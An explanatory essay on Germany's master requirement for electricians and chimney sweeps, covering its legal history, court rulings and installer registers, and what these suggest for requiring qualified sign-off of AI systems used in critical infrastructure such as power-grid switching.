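# Germany's master requirement for electricians and chimney sweeps, and what it suggests for licensing AI in critical systems

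## The German master requirement and the idea of sign-off for AI

The master requirement (Meisterpflicht) in German trade law allows a firm in certain skilled trades to operate only if a qualified person directs its technical work. That person is normally a master (Meister), a tradesperson who has passed the state-regulated master's examination in the trade. The rule covers electricians, chimney sweeps, roofers, opticians, bakers and about four dozen other trades. Several authors and engineering bodies want a comparable rule for artificial intelligence (AI) that would require a qualified, accountable person to approve a system before anyone uses it where its failure can injure people.

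### What a master is

The title of master has medieval roots, but candidates now earn it by passing a public examination. ZDH's *The German Meister Qualification*, a short guide from the national confederation of the skilled crafts, describes the usual route. A future master electrician first completes an apprenticeship in a firm, which usually takes three years and ends with the journeyman's examination. A journeyman can do electrical work as an employee for a whole career. To open a firm, a journeyman ordinarily takes a course lasting one year full-time or two years part-time, and then passes the master's examination before a state board.

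Germany's federal Crafts Code (Handwerksordnung, HwO) lets someone who has passed the journeyman's examination after an apprenticeship of normal length go straight on to the master's examination in the same trade (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Ordnung des Handwerks (Handwerksordnung)*, 1953). A candidate from an unrelated trade needs some years of practice in the new one, and the examiners may require three at most. A master can therefore be quite young, and the certificate is evidence of tested ability more than of years on the job.

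The master examination also covers more than technical skill. Its four parts are practical work, the theory of the trade, business and law, and the teaching of apprentices. According to ZDH, the last two are the same for every craft, so electricians and confectioners take the same ones. Two of the four parts therefore have little to do with electrical safety.

About 90 trades offer a master's qualification, but only 53 require it of anyone who wants to run a business. Violin makers, for example, can earn the title but don't need it to open a workshop.

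### The basic rule

Annex A of the Crafts Code lists the trades that are subject to the master requirement. A firm may practise one of these licensed trades only if its owner, whether a person, a company or a partnership, is listed in the crafts register. The regional chamber of crafts, a public body to which the firms belong, keeps the register. It enters an owner once the firm's technical manager (Betriebsleiter), who directs its trade work, proves the necessary qualification.

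In a small firm, the owner and the technical manager are usually the same master. But Deutscher Handwerkskammertag's *Leitfaden Abgrenzung*, a guide that the chambers of crafts publish jointly with the chambers of industry and commerce, confirms that an owner without the qualification may employ someone who has it. An investor with no electrical training can therefore own an electrical firm, provided a master electrician runs the technical side. If that master leaves, the owner must appoint another without delay. The authorities can order a firm that trades in breach of the code to stop.

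The code also accepts people who are not masters. Engineers and graduates of technical colleges can qualify if their subject matches the trade. Journeymen can qualify after six years in the trade, including four in a position of responsibility, except in chimney sweeping and a handful of health trades. Every route requires a named individual whose competence somebody has checked.

The Crafts Code does not require a master to carry out each job or to stand beside the people who do, and many craft firms, especially in construction, employ large numbers of unskilled workers. The chambers' guide describes the technical manager as responsible for the work from planning through to the final check. Under the guide, the manager should be able to supervise employees in detail and give them instructions, but need not actually intervene.

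The guide offers this description as one way to tell a craft firm from an industrial one. The statute does not define the difference, so the courts have had to work it out. The distinction matters because the master requirement does not apply to industrial manufacturers. In a craft firm, one person can direct the technical work from the overall plan down to the single operation. Mass production for an anonymous market, with each worker confined to one step, points towards industry. Size alone does not decide the matter, and the guide allows that a bakery with 600 employees may still count as a craft business. A single master may not oversee 600 bakers closely, but the law still treats craft work as work that one competent person can direct.

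The list of licensed trades has changed substantially twice this century. A 2004 reform cut it from 94 trades to 41, according to DIW Wochenbericht (2019), the weekly of a Berlin economic research institute. The government's main argument was that only danger to other people's life or health justifies requiring a licence. In February 2020 parliament restored twelve trades, including tilers and parquet layers, which brought the list to 53 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung der Handwerksordnung und anderer handwerksrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2020). Electricians and chimney sweeps stayed on the list throughout.

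### Sign-off for an AI system

Control room staff at a company that runs a regional power grid open and close switches remotely to route current around a line that is out for repair or to relieve an overloaded transformer. The company might buy an AI system that reads measurements from the network and recommends which switches to operate. The recommendations would usually be good and save minutes, but a bad one could overload a second line and black out a town, or put voltage on a cable that a repair crew is handling.

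Such a system is a critical system, meaning its failure can kill or injure people or interrupt an essential service. Under a rule of qualified sign-off, the company could not use it until a named person with the required qualification had approved it. That person, the signer, would answer for the approval.

Signing off an AI system is a different safeguard from having a human operator confirm each recommendation before anything happens. The operator judges one switching action, often in seconds, while the signer judged months earlier whether the system was fit to make recommendations at all, including on which parts of the network, with what test results, and with what fallback when sensors fail. A grid company could have either safeguard without the other. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations may well confirm the next one without much thought, which is one reason to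 have someone examine the system beforehand.

The grid company buying an AI system is in a similar position to a homeowner hiring a master electrician. The homeowner cannot see whether the electrician connected the earth wire behind the plaster, and if the electrician did not, the person who gets the shock may be a tenant or guest who never hired anyone. The grid company can test its AI system more thoroughly than a homeowner can test the wiring, but it cannot tell from inspecting a trained model what the model will recommend in an unprecedented storm. Here too, the people at risk, the town and the repair crew, had no part in the purchase. In both cases, a qualified person's judgment substitutes for a check that the affected people cannot make themselves.

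### Person, firm, product and installation

This likeness hides a difference in what each rule takes hold of. A state that wants to prevent dangerous work can control four things.

It can control the **person**, by letting only people who have proven their competence do or direct the work. They take the examination once, and the result carries over from job to job.

The state can control the firm by allowing it to trade only while it meets set conditions. A firm has staff, tools, records and money, and the state can close it.

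It can control the **product** by having someone assess a design before sale or use. This product approval applies to the product rather than its maker, and it covers every identical copy.

Or it can control the **installation in use**, such as a boiler in a particular cellar with a particular flue. An inspector examines that installation and can come back to check it again.

Each kind of control misses failures that another would catch. Even a skilled electrician can fit a circuit breaker from a defective batch. A sound breaker gives no protection if an incompetent fitter connects it wrongly. A correctly installed stove can still fill a flat with carbon monoxide years later if a bird nests in the chimney or the owner seals the windows.

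The two German rules and the AI proposal occupy different places in this scheme.

| What the state controls | Electrician rule in the Crafts Code | Chimney sweep rule | Qualified sign-off for AI, in its simplest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The technical manager must be a master or hold an equivalent qualification | The same condition applies, and the state also appoints one master for each district | The signer must hold a set qualification |
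| Firm | The owner needs an entry in the crafts register | The owner needs an entry in the crafts register | No condition |
| Product | No condition; separate product law applies | No condition; separate product law applies | The signer approves the system before use |
| Installation in use | No routine inspection | The district's master approves new installations and returns to inspect them | No condition after approval |

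Under the electrician rule, the state tests one person and then relies on that person's position in the firm to affect hundreds of jobs that no official will ever see. The Crafts Code does not require a master's signature on a finished job, so the common summary of the German rule as "a master has to sign off the work" is wrong as far as this statute goes. The rule works only if the master actually directs the firm. Its purpose is defeated if a firm meets the formal requirement with a nominal master, whose name gets the firm into the register but who takes no part in its work.

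Chimney sweeps face the same two conditions and a third. Their law divides the trade into a competitive part and an official part, and property owners can choose their sweep only for the competitive part. The federal government explains in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Schornsteinfeger-Handwerksgesetzes* (2024) that, for the official part, the state gives public authority to a self-employed master for a fixed district. Landkreis Leipzig's *Hinweise zum Vollzug SchfHwG*, a guide for property owners in that county, describes this district chimney sweep as a private individual who can issue binding notices of a kind that otherwise only a public authority may issue.

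The district chimney sweep approves a heating installation when someone builds or alters it, inspects it periodically, lays down in writing what work it needs, and checks that the owner has had the work done, according to the Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft, Verkehr und Bauen, the economics ministry of Lower Saxony. The periodic inspection takes place twice in seven years, according to Haus & Grund's *Bevollmächtigter Bezirksschornsteinfeger* (2025), a leaflet from the property owners' association. So an outsider with official powers inspects another firm's work, and that firm has no say in who the inspector is.

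Sign-off for AI combines a person's qualification with a product's approval, which neither German rule does. In the grid example, a qualified person judges a system, and the permission then applies to the system. This creates a problem of scale that electricians rarely face. A master who misjudges a job endangers one building, but if a vendor sells the same switching software to forty grid companies on one approval, a single misjudgment affects forty control rooms. In this respect the vendor is more like an industrial manufacturer, which the master requirement does not cover, than an electrical firm.

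The simplest form of sign-off also doesn't specify who employs or appoints the signer. An engineer employed by the vendor would, like the technical manager, know the work closely but earn a salary that depends on its sale. An engineer assigned by the state would be more like the district chimney sweep, independent of the vendor but reliant on whatever the vendor discloses. Their signatures would provide different levels of assurance even if both engineers held the same qualification.

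In 2003, when the upper house of parliament objected that shortening the list of trades that require a master's certificate would harm consumers, the German federal government replied that nothing, including the certificate, can guarantee faultless work. The reply appears in Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Einteilung der Gewerbe in der Handwerksordnung und das Kriterium der Gefahrgeneigtheit* (2019), a compilation by parliament's research service. Any safety benefit of the requirement may come from the examination, a competent person's daily direction of the firm, the threat of closure or, for heating installations, the return visits. A rule for AI could copy any of these without the others.

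The lessons for AI depend on which parts of the German system produce safety, and which of those would also work for software. If the safety comes mainly from the examination, AI needs a good examination and people able to pass it. But if it comes mainly from the return visits, requiring only a single signature before launch would leave out the most important part. Even a part that works for wiring may not work for software, because wiring stays as the electrician left it until someone opens the wall, whereas a vendor can replace the software in all forty control rooms overnight.

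## Deciding which work needs a qualified person

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits which work the state can reserve for qualified people. Article 12 guarantees free choice of occupation, and a compulsory certificate restricts that freedom. *Der Kulturgüterschutz im Zusammenhang mit der Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht für Handwerke* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019) sets out the conditions for such a restriction. Parliament may require a personal qualification only to protect a particularly important public interest. The requirement must be capable of serving that interest, no less restrictive measure may work equally well, and the burden on the people it excludes must be reasonable.

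Parliament passed the Crafts Code in 1953 to maintain the standard of craft work and secure the training of apprentices, not because the work was dangerous. Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, accepted both aims in 1961. Because these aims apply to confectioners as well as electricians, they could justify a master requirement for a very long list of trades.

### The danger criterion

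By 2003, Germany and Luxembourg were the only European countries where the hurdles for entering a trade were as high as the master requirement, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Arbeit* (2003), a report from its economics committee. The governing Social Democrats and Greens proposed to keep the requirement only for trades that met a new danger criterion (Gefahrgeneigtheit).

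*Zum Begriff der Gefahrgeneigtheit im Handwerksrecht* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019) traces the danger criterion through the bill and later case law. A trade meets it if bad work threatens the life or health of third parties and the work therefore calls for especially thorough training. The danger has to be characteristic of the trade, and both its frequency and its likelihood count. A dangerous trade could stay on the list only if simpler ways of protecting people did not exist, could not be created or would not be enough. This condition, set out in the reasons for the bill, is the constitutional test of milder means.

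The drafters then briefly went through the trades. They noted that concrete parts can fall on people, a joiner's staircase can collapse, faulty electrical work can cause shocks and explosions, and an optician can measure wrongly. They released trades from the master requirement if their risks were no more frequent or serious than the ordinary risks of life. One of these was the vessel and apparatus builder, formerly called the coppersmith. Making boilers for the chemical industry can be dangerous, but Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote the drafters' answer that the law had never reserved that work for coppersmiths, so it could not make their trade dangerous.

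Electricians were an easy case. A court in Lüneburg had already counted them among the "danger trades" in a 1992 dispute over lightning conductors and earthing. It reasoned that nobody could build these safely without the theory that the master's examination covers.

### How hairdressers and painters stayed on the list

The bill would have cut the list to 29 trades, and the Bundesrat (2003), the upper house, objected that this would undermine the master's certificate. It wanted parliament to weigh a second criterion, the number of apprentices a trade trains. That number has no connection with how dangerous the trade's work is.

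The government answered that about two thirds of training places were in trades that would stay on the list anyway. Most craft firms trained no apprentices even with the entry barrier in place. Landscape gardening, which the Crafts Code does not cover, trained at as high a rate as the crafts, according to its association's figures. These are good arguments, but the bill needed the upper house's consent. The two houses settled in a mediation committee, and parliament adopted the committee's proposal, Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Vermittlungsausschusses* (2003), three days later. The final law kept 41 trades on the list and accepted training, alongside danger, as a reason for keeping a trade there.

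The original bill would have exempted trades including hairdressers and painters from the master requirement, but the compromise kept the requirement for them. The legislative papers contain no concrete reason for keeping it for painters.

The Federal Constitutional Court returned to the subject two years later, in a case under the old law. A carpenter with ten years' experience had registered a business for fitting prefabricated parts, but the authorities refused to register him for carpentry because he had no master's certificate. He did carpentry and roofing anyway, turned over about a million euros, and was fined. The court's *Order of 5 December 2005, 1 BvR 1730/02* (2005) found that the fine violated his freedom of occupation.

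The court doubted that the rules in force until the end of 2003 had still been proportionate, but it did not strike down the master requirement. Craftsmen from other EU countries could set up in Germany with several years of senior experience and no equivalent of the master's examination, so it was hard to see why a German carpenter had to spend so much more time and money to enter the same market. The argument that masters were needed to train apprentices had also weakened, because the 2003 reform itself let other qualified people, such as journeymen with a teaching certificate, train them. The court concluded that the authorities should have applied the code's exemption for experienced craftsmen generously, but in practice they had asked for knowledge close to a master's.

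After that, the training criterion alone was weak support for keeping a trade under the master requirement. In *Gewerbekonkretisierung bei Eintragungspflicht eines Handwerksbetriebs; richtiger Beklagter bei Feststellungsklage* (2011), the Federal Administrative Court considered whether hairdressing had any other support. A trained hairdresser who had been employed for three years wanted to run a "mobile hair care" business without registering. The court dismissed her claim because she had sued the chamber of crafts instead of the authority that can close a business, but it also explained why she would have lost anyway.

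The lower court had made no findings about danger, so the federal judges relied on what they called generally known facts. Chemicals that perm or colour hair can injure skin and eyes, and a court in Bremen had just decided a case about a burnt scalp. The judges left open whether scissors near the head would have been enough, and whether training alone could justify the requirement. In their reading, the mediation committee had corrected an incomplete list of dangerous trades. The papers do not rule this out, but they contain little to support it.

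In the more useful part of the judgment, the court considered whether less restrictive measures would be enough. The hairdresser could point to hygiene rules, consumer protection, workplace safety law and liability for damages. The court replied that some of these protect only employees or apply only after an injury, and that the rest regulate conduct without ensuring that anyone competent supervises the salon. This is the best argument in the German debate for requiring a qualified person, because rules of conduct cannot supply competent supervision. It does not show that the person needs a master's certificate, and the court relied heavily on the fact that experienced journeymen could qualify without one.

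The exceptions fit poorly with the court's view. Hairdressers who travel and call on customers unannounced need no registration, although they can use the same chemicals as registered ones. The court answered that these hairdressers had too small a share of the market to lower the general level of safety.

In 2014 the same court found that painters' work poses a danger. Customers can fall ill if a painter doesn't allow enough time for drying and ventilation or uses unsuitable paint indoors, and some solvents catch fire easily. Otherwise the court deferred to parliament's judgment.

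Several legal scholars cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages call the sorting of trades arbitrary and find no sign that parliament examined the danger of each one. Some add that so many exceptions make the criterion absurd. The criticism of the procedure is fair. Courts ask only whether parliament could reasonably have seen a danger, and one can find some danger in most manual work. Solvents are flammable, for example, but the 2003 criterion also depended on how often people get hurt and whether the danger defines the trade. The court's reasons for hairdressers and painters contain no accident figures.

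Hairdressers remain on the list. In August 2026 the economics ministry issued new rules for the practical and theoretical parts of their master's examination, the *Verordnung über die Meisterprüfung in den Teilen I und II im Friseur-Handwerk* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

### Why twelve trades came back

In a joint press release, the governing conservatives and Social Democrats announced that they would restore the master requirement for twelve trades, using "clear, objective" criteria (CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion, *Reform der Handwerksordnung kommt*, 2019). The two criteria were danger and the protection of cultural property.

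The 2019 bill defined danger more loosely than the 2003 wording, under which danger had to characterise the trade. A trade now qualified for the master requirement if some of its work had to be expert and of high quality to protect the craftsmen and, above all, the consumers who come into contact with the product. The twelve trades that qualified included vessel and apparatus builders, whose trade the 2003 drafters had expressly found to lack relevant danger.

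The bill explicitly cited cultural heritage for three of the trades: turners and wooden toy makers, coopers, and organ builders. Coopers' firms had fallen from 168 in 2000 to 62 in 2017, and the drafters feared that the knowledge of barrel-making would disappear. An incompetent restorer can ruin a centuries-old organ for good. These may be sound reasons to support a craft, but requiring a certificate for barrel-making protects the craft and has little to do with anyone's safety.

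The constitution lets parliament decide which public interests are important enough to justify a master requirement, and the courts step in only if the choice is plainly wrong or conflicts with constitutional values. In *Verfassungs- und europarechtliche Statthaftigkeit der Rückführung von Anlage B1*, an opinion commissioned by the national crafts confederation, Burgi (2018) went further and accepted consumer protection, support for small businesses and better-functioning markets as possible grounds. But even he thought each craft had to be assessed separately to decide whether the burden was reasonable.

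A trade's place on the German list is poor evidence that the trade is dangerous, because the list also reflects training, heritage and the votes of the upper house. A legislator who wants a model for AI would do better to copy the 2003 criterion, including its requirements that the danger be characteristic of the trade and that less restrictive measures be considered, than to reason from which trades need a master.

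### When a safer product replaces the installer

Plug-in solar panels are an example of a less restrictive measure that works. An electrical firm must connect a conventional rooftop system, but tenants can hang a plug-in set on the balcony and plug it into a socket themselves. The set consists of one or a few panels and an inverter, which turns their direct current into household current.

The plug-in solar set creates electrical dangers. If someone pulls the plug in sunshine, the pins could be live. The panels also feed current into the circuit behind the circuit breaker, which measures only the current from the grid. An inverter delivering 800 watts at 230 volts adds about 3.5 amperes, so a cable behind a 16-ampere breaker could carry around 19.5 amperes without tripping it.

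Germany dealt with these dangers mainly by limiting the product. Since May 2024 the Renewable Energy Sources Act has allowed simplified connection for sets with up to 2,000 watts of panels and an inverter of at most 800 volt-amperes, roughly 800 watts. The owner registers the set online with the Federal Network Agency, and the grid operator may not demand a separate notification. A product standard, DIN VDE V 0126-95, followed in December 2025. It permits an ordinary household plug for sets with up to 960 watts of panels if the plug's design or the inverter's shutdown protects anyone who touches the pins. Larger sets need a special connector.

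Balcony solar panels can be installed without a check by a master electrician. Their electrical safety comes from a low power limit and an inverter that shuts down when it loses the grid, which protect even a tenant who knows nothing about electricity. These measures don't repair old wiring or prevent a badly mounted panel from falling on a passer-by. But they reduce the electrical danger enough that requiring an electrician for every installation would be hard to justify under the 2003 test.

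For AI, this means that a dangerous subject is not enough to justify requiring a qualified person to sign off. The legislator also has to ask whether somebody could limit the system so that its worst mistake does little harm, even if the people who install it know nothing about AI.

### What the EU's AI Act puts on its list

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already sorts AI systems by danger. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. So does a system whose provider intends it for a use listed in an annex, including as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

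Much depends on the term "safety component", which the Act as adopted defines as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The software that recommends switching operations to a grid company meets this definition, since a wrong recommendation could injure a repair crew. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its example is the monitoring of water pressure. A vendor with a large contract at stake would have reason to argue that switching software runs the grid and does not protect it. The argument would probably fail, because recitals help interpret the articles but do not override them.

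The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, for instance where the system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. Similarly, listing a trade in the Crafts Code does not reserve every task in it, and a task that someone can learn within three months is not essential to the trade. In the hairdresser's case, the Federal Administrative Court used the training plan as a guide. The plan allots 31 weeks to cutting, 21 to colouring and 14 to perms, so perms exceeded the three-month threshold by about a week.

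General-purpose models fit badly into any such list. A licensed trade covers a fairly stable set of tasks, but the same language model can draft letters and interpret relay readings. Since almost all its uses are harmless, danger is not characteristic of the model in the sense used in the 2003 reform. Listing the model would require a qualified person to sign off on letters, while leaving it off the list would leave the relay work unregulated.

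The Act regulates general-purpose models separately and attaches the high-risk label to a system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's role. This works when somebody declares a purpose, but less well when a control room engineer pastes network readings into an office chatbot and asks which switch to open. The German court had an easier job with "mobile hair care" because it could ignore the name and look at what the business did, which was cutting, perming and colouring hair.

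### Sector, harm and autonomy

A rule could require sign-off based on an AI system's sector, the harm it could cause, or how much it does without a human. Suppose the grid company runs two AI systems. One recommends switching operations, and an operator confirms each one. The other is a chatbot that uses the manuals to answer maintenance technicians' questions, mostly about part numbers and service intervals.

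Drawing the line by sector is the easiest to administer, and it covers both the switching software and the chatbot that looks up part numbers, because both serve the electricity supply. That is right for the switching software but excessive for the chatbot, just as requiring a licence for every task on a building site would be. A sector rule would also miss the same switching software in a chemical plant with its own network if the law did not list chemical plants.

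Possible harm separates the two systems better, but it stops doing so when a technician asks the chatbot how to isolate a transformer before opening it, because the technician may die if the answer leaves out a step. One dangerous question among a thousand harmless ones poses the same problem as the joiner's staircase. A legislator who asks only whether the system could ever injure someone will end up licensing nearly everything, much as the courts found a danger in paint. The legislator also has to consider how often dangerous questions come up and whether answering them is part of the system's normal work.

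Drawing the line at autonomy gives the oddest results. It would exempt both the chatbot, which never operates anything, and the more dangerous switching software, which only makes recommendations. It would cover the switching software only once the company let it operate switches directly, which may take no more than a change of settings. Autonomy is more useful for judging whether the operator's confirmation is an adequate milder means than for deciding whether there is a danger.

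It would be better to start with what the system does and how seriously its ordinary mistakes can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and only then look for less restrictive measures. For the chatbot, the company can simply block questions about isolation and send technicians to the approved written procedure. The typical mistake would then be a wrong part number. If testing shows that the block works, requiring a qualified person to sign off would add little.

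For the switching software, the company could install an interlock, a separate program with fixed rules that rejects any operation that would overload a line or energise a section under repair. A good interlock would do for the software roughly what the power limit does for the balcony panel. But it can protect a repair crew only if somebody has entered the crew's location correctly, and it would not stop a recommendation that is safe for every line but leaves a hospital without power. A qualified person's judgment would be worth paying for to cover those gaps, and that person would need to examine the interlock and the work records at least as closely as the AI model.

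## How an electrical firm gets permission to work

An electrician who wants to open a firm in Germany needs approval from two bodies, though newcomers from abroad often hear only about the first. The chamber of crafts decides whether the firm may trade at all. The operator of the local power grid then decides whether it may work on installations connected to that grid, which include the wiring of almost any house.

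Suppose an employed electrician in Stuttgart has her journeyman's certificate and wants to start a firm that installs car chargers and home batteries.

### The master's examination

Her most obvious route is the master's course and examination. Fees are several thousand euros, and a full-time student also gives up a year's wages. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Elektrotechnikermeisterverordnung* (2024), the ordinance for this trade, has governed the practical and theoretical parts of the examination since March 2024. She chooses to specialise in energy and building technology, automation, or the integration of building systems.

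For the practical part, she has four working days to complete a project modelled on a customer's order. She designs the installation, does the calculations and works out a price. She then builds and programs the installation, takes measurements and writes test reports. She defends her decisions in an oral examination of up to 30 minutes. After that, she has four hours to find and repair faults in equipment from the two specialisms she did not choose, so someone who only wants to wire houses must also be able to repair an automation system.

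The theory part consists of three written papers of three hours each. One covers working out what a customer needs and making an offer, another covers carrying out, checking and handing over the work, and the third covers running the firm, including hourly rates, marketing and deploying apprentices. Business therefore takes up a third of the trade theory, and candidates in every craft also take two further parts on business, law and teaching.

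A weakness of the marking scheme is that a candidate could hand in hopeless test records and still become a master electrician. Planning and building each count for 45 percent of the project, while the measurements and test reports count for 10 percent. The project makes up half of the practical part, so these records are worth only 5 percent of that part.

The examiners issue a separate document, the safety certificate (Sicherheitsschein), only to candidates who score at least half marks in each of four components: the test records, the oral examination, and the written papers on planning the work and on carrying it out. The paper on running a firm doesn't count. A master without the certificate can still get a firm into the crafts register, but the grid operator will want more proof.

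### Other ways into the crafts register

As an experienced journeyman, she may be able to skip the master's examination. She must have held a position of responsibility, which the Crafts Code, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, defines as one in which her employer let her make her own decisions for the firm or a substantial part of it. References and job descriptions can prove this, and the authorities normally presume that she learned enough about business on the job. *Practise and entry possibilities in the German skilled crafts sector*, an English-language overview from the Chamber of Skilled Crafts Frankfurt-Rhein-Main, reports that 26,729 people across all trades used this route between 2004 and 2010.

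Engineers with a matching degree don't even need to prove practical experience. An electrical engineer who has never wired a house can therefore qualify under the crafts register's rules to direct an electrical firm.

People can get an exceptional permit if the master's examination would be an unreasonable burden for them, for instance because of their age or because they want to do only one narrow kind of work. They still have to prove their knowledge and skill. The authority can attach conditions, set an end date or limit the permit to part of the trade. Someone who already runs a firm in one licensed trade can also get permission for another. A heating installer might do this to wire heat pumps.

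Craftsmen from other EU countries can use experience abroad in place of a German examination. Six uninterrupted years as a self-employed electrician or a manager are enough, or three after a three-year apprenticeship. If the experience falls short, the chamber compares the applicant's training with German training and can require the applicant to make up the differences. A firm from another EU country that works in Germany temporarily only has to register the service with the chamber. These easier terms made the Federal Constitutional Court doubt whether Germany was treating a German carpenter fairly.

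The founder can also hire a technical manager, an option that sole owners have had only since the 2004 reform. If the owner dies, the code now allows a spouse or heir to carry on the business without any qualification, but the successor has to appoint a technical manager without delay.

### What the technical manager must do

Suppose the electrician passes the examination but has no capital, and an investor hires her as technical manager. *Der handwerkliche Betriebsleiter*, a leaflet from the Ulm chamber of crafts (Handwerkskammer), sets out her duties. She has to steer and supervise the technical work as it happens, not just check the results. She must have final authority over technical questions, prevent or correct bad work, and visit the sites regularly.

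The manager doesn't have to be on site all day, but for especially dangerous work such as electrical and gas installation, she must be available throughout working hours and able to get to an emergency quickly. The chamber is stricter with hairdressers and opticians, whose manager must be on the premises the whole time, even though their work is less dangerous. The chamber's reason is that staff perform these services on the customer's body in a short time. A perm can be finished before a manager could drive across town, while a wiring job often lasts for days.

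The chamber also examines her contract. A second job she can't leave at will normally rules her out. If her pay is below what a master usually earns for those hours, the chamber assumes she will not really direct the work and refuses the registration. These checks are meant to catch masters who hold the post in name only.

The Ulm chamber thus requires more of her than the chambers' joint guide does, since she must actually intervene when something is wrong. But it doesn't expect her to inspect every job, and with eight fitters on eight sites she couldn't. The safety of a particular socket depends on how she directs the firm, including whom she sends out alone, which sites she visits and whether she reads the test reports.

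Her liability depends on her own degree of fault. If she damages a customer's property through slight carelessness, her employer can't recover the cost from her. For ordinary negligence they share the loss, and for gross negligence she may have to bear all of it. Customers normally claim against the firm, because their contract is with it, but someone she injures can sue her directly. In criminal law she takes the employer's place for everything within her field, and prosecutors can charge her with negligent injury or negligent homicide.

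An investor who owns the firm is also responsible if they chose an unsuitable manager, or if they could see that she was neglecting a duty and did nothing.

### The grid operator's register

The firm is now in the crafts register and may trade as an electrical business, but it can't yet install a car charger in an ordinary house. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Niederspannungsanschlussverordnung* (2006), the ordinance on connections to the low-voltage grid, reserves most work behind a building's main fuse for the grid operator and firms in an installer register. Each grid operator keeps such a register. Maintenance behind the meter is exempt, so any electrical firm may replace a broken socket with an identical one.

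This second requirement is easy to miss because a different body administers it under a different law. Handwerkskammer Münster tells firms in a one-page leaflet, *Informationen zur Eintragungspflicht in ein Installateurverzeichnis*, that it can't advise them on this requirement and refers them to the grid operator. Gas and water have similar installer registers. The European Commission has examined the gas register under EU law and called for changes, according to a draft in the Bundestag's papers.

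A grid operator may make entry depend only on sufficient technical qualification. An energy industry association and an electrical trades association have agreed on what that means in their joint committee's principles, *Grundsätze für die Zusammenarbeit von Netzbetreibern und Elektrotechniker-Handwerk* (Bundes-Installateurausschuss, 2025). The firm must name a responsible electrical specialist, either the owner or a permanent employee, who can supervise the work in person at any time during normal hours. In a small firm, the technical manager usually fills this role.

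For a recent master, the safety certificate proves the necessary knowledge. Most others have to pass a separate examination, which the Bundes-Installateurausschuss's *Verfahrensordnung Sachkundenachweis für den Anschluss elektrischer Anlagen an das Niederspannungsnetz* (2026) has governed since January 2026. It consists of a 120-minute written part, a 45-minute practical part on testing, measuring and finding faults, and a 30-minute oral part. Candidates need at least half marks in each part, and anyone who fails one must repeat all three. The panel has at least three members, if possible one each from the trade, a grid operator and a training centre. Candidates may consult the published standards except during the oral part, but they may not use calculation programs or AI.

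| Qualification | Basis for the crafts register | Further proof for the installer register |
|---|---|---|
| Master electrician under the rules since June 2002 | Master's certificate | Safety certificate or, without it, the separate examination |
| Master electrical installer under earlier rules | Master's certificate | No further examination |
| Engineer or technician | Degree or diploma in a matching subject | Separate examination |
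| Experienced journeyman | Permit based on six years of work | Separate examination |
| Holder of an exceptional permit | Permit based on proven knowledge and skill | Separate examination |
| Craftsman from another EU country who settles in Germany | Recognised experience or training | Separate examination |

The requirements for the second register fill many of the gaps left by the first. An engineer with no practical experience has to use a meter to find a fault in front of examiners. Heating installers who add electrical work must first take a 240-hour basic course and an 80-hour course on the technical rules. Someone whose permit is limited to solar work can sit the examination only if the permit covers the alternating-current side, which connects to the house and the grid.

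The firm also needs equipment, including a voltage tester and instruments for measuring insulation, the resistance of a fault path and the response of safety switches. *Zusammenstellung der gefassten Beschlüsse des Landesinstallateurausschusses Baden-Württemberg* (2012) compiled rules under which an inspector visited the workshop before a firm's first registration and charged 120 euros. The federal principles of 2025 are less demanding. The firm can prove it has the equipment with a signed checklist, and an outside inspector's signature is optional.

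A firm registered with one grid operator may work in every other operator's area. If its last responsible specialist leaves, its registration is suspended at once, and the operator can delete it if the firm doesn't hire a replacement within three months. A registered firm may not lend its name to work by unregistered outsiders. The operator must warn a firm before striking it off for this, but can strike it off without warning for tampering with a meter.

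### From the finished wiring to a live connection

The firm's first customer wants a car charger and a new socket in the garage. The customer has to notify the grid operator before the charger goes into service. The operator also has to consent, and must reply within two months, if the chargers on the property add up to more than 12 kilovolt-amperes, as a single 22-kilowatt charger would. A common 11-kilowatt charger stays below that limit.

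A journeyman from the firm lays the cables and connects the devices. Before handover, somebody has to check the work under DIN VDE 0100-600, the standard for the first test of an electrical installation. This involves a visual inspection, for instance to see whether the cable is thick enough and the protective conductor is connected, as well as measurements. For the insulation test, the electrician switches the circuit off and applies a voltage, usually 500 volts, between wires that should be separate. If a nail has gone through the cable, current leaks between the wires and the measured resistance drops.

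Another measurement checks whether the circuit breaker would react to a fault. Suppose a live wire comes loose and touches the metal casing of a machine. Current then flows through the protective conductor back to the transformer, and the breaker must cut it off before anyone is hurt. A common household breaker rated at 16 amperes is certain to trip instantly only at five times that current, or 80 amperes. At 230 volts, the resistance of the whole path must therefore be no higher than

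230 V ÷ 80 A ≈ 2.9 ohms.

If a loose terminal raises the resistance to 5 ohms, only 46 amperes flow. The breaker may then take several seconds to trip, and the casing stays live until it does. The customer wouldn't notice the loose terminal, because a lamp plugged into that socket would still work.

Sockets like this one normally have a second protection, a residual-current device, which compares the current flowing out with the current coming back. It switches off the power when a small part of the current doesn't return, perhaps because it is flowing through a person. The electrician tests the device by leaking a small current and measuring how quickly the power switches off.

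The electrician enters the readings in a test report and completes a commissioning report. The ordinance does not require the master to take or countersign the readings. Only the grid operator, or someone with its consent, may switch on the part of the installation closest to the grid. The installing firm itself switches on the circuits behind a defined disconnection point. Under the Baden-Württemberg rules, forms from a dependent branch had to carry the main firm's stamp, which shows that the grid operator holds the main firm responsible.

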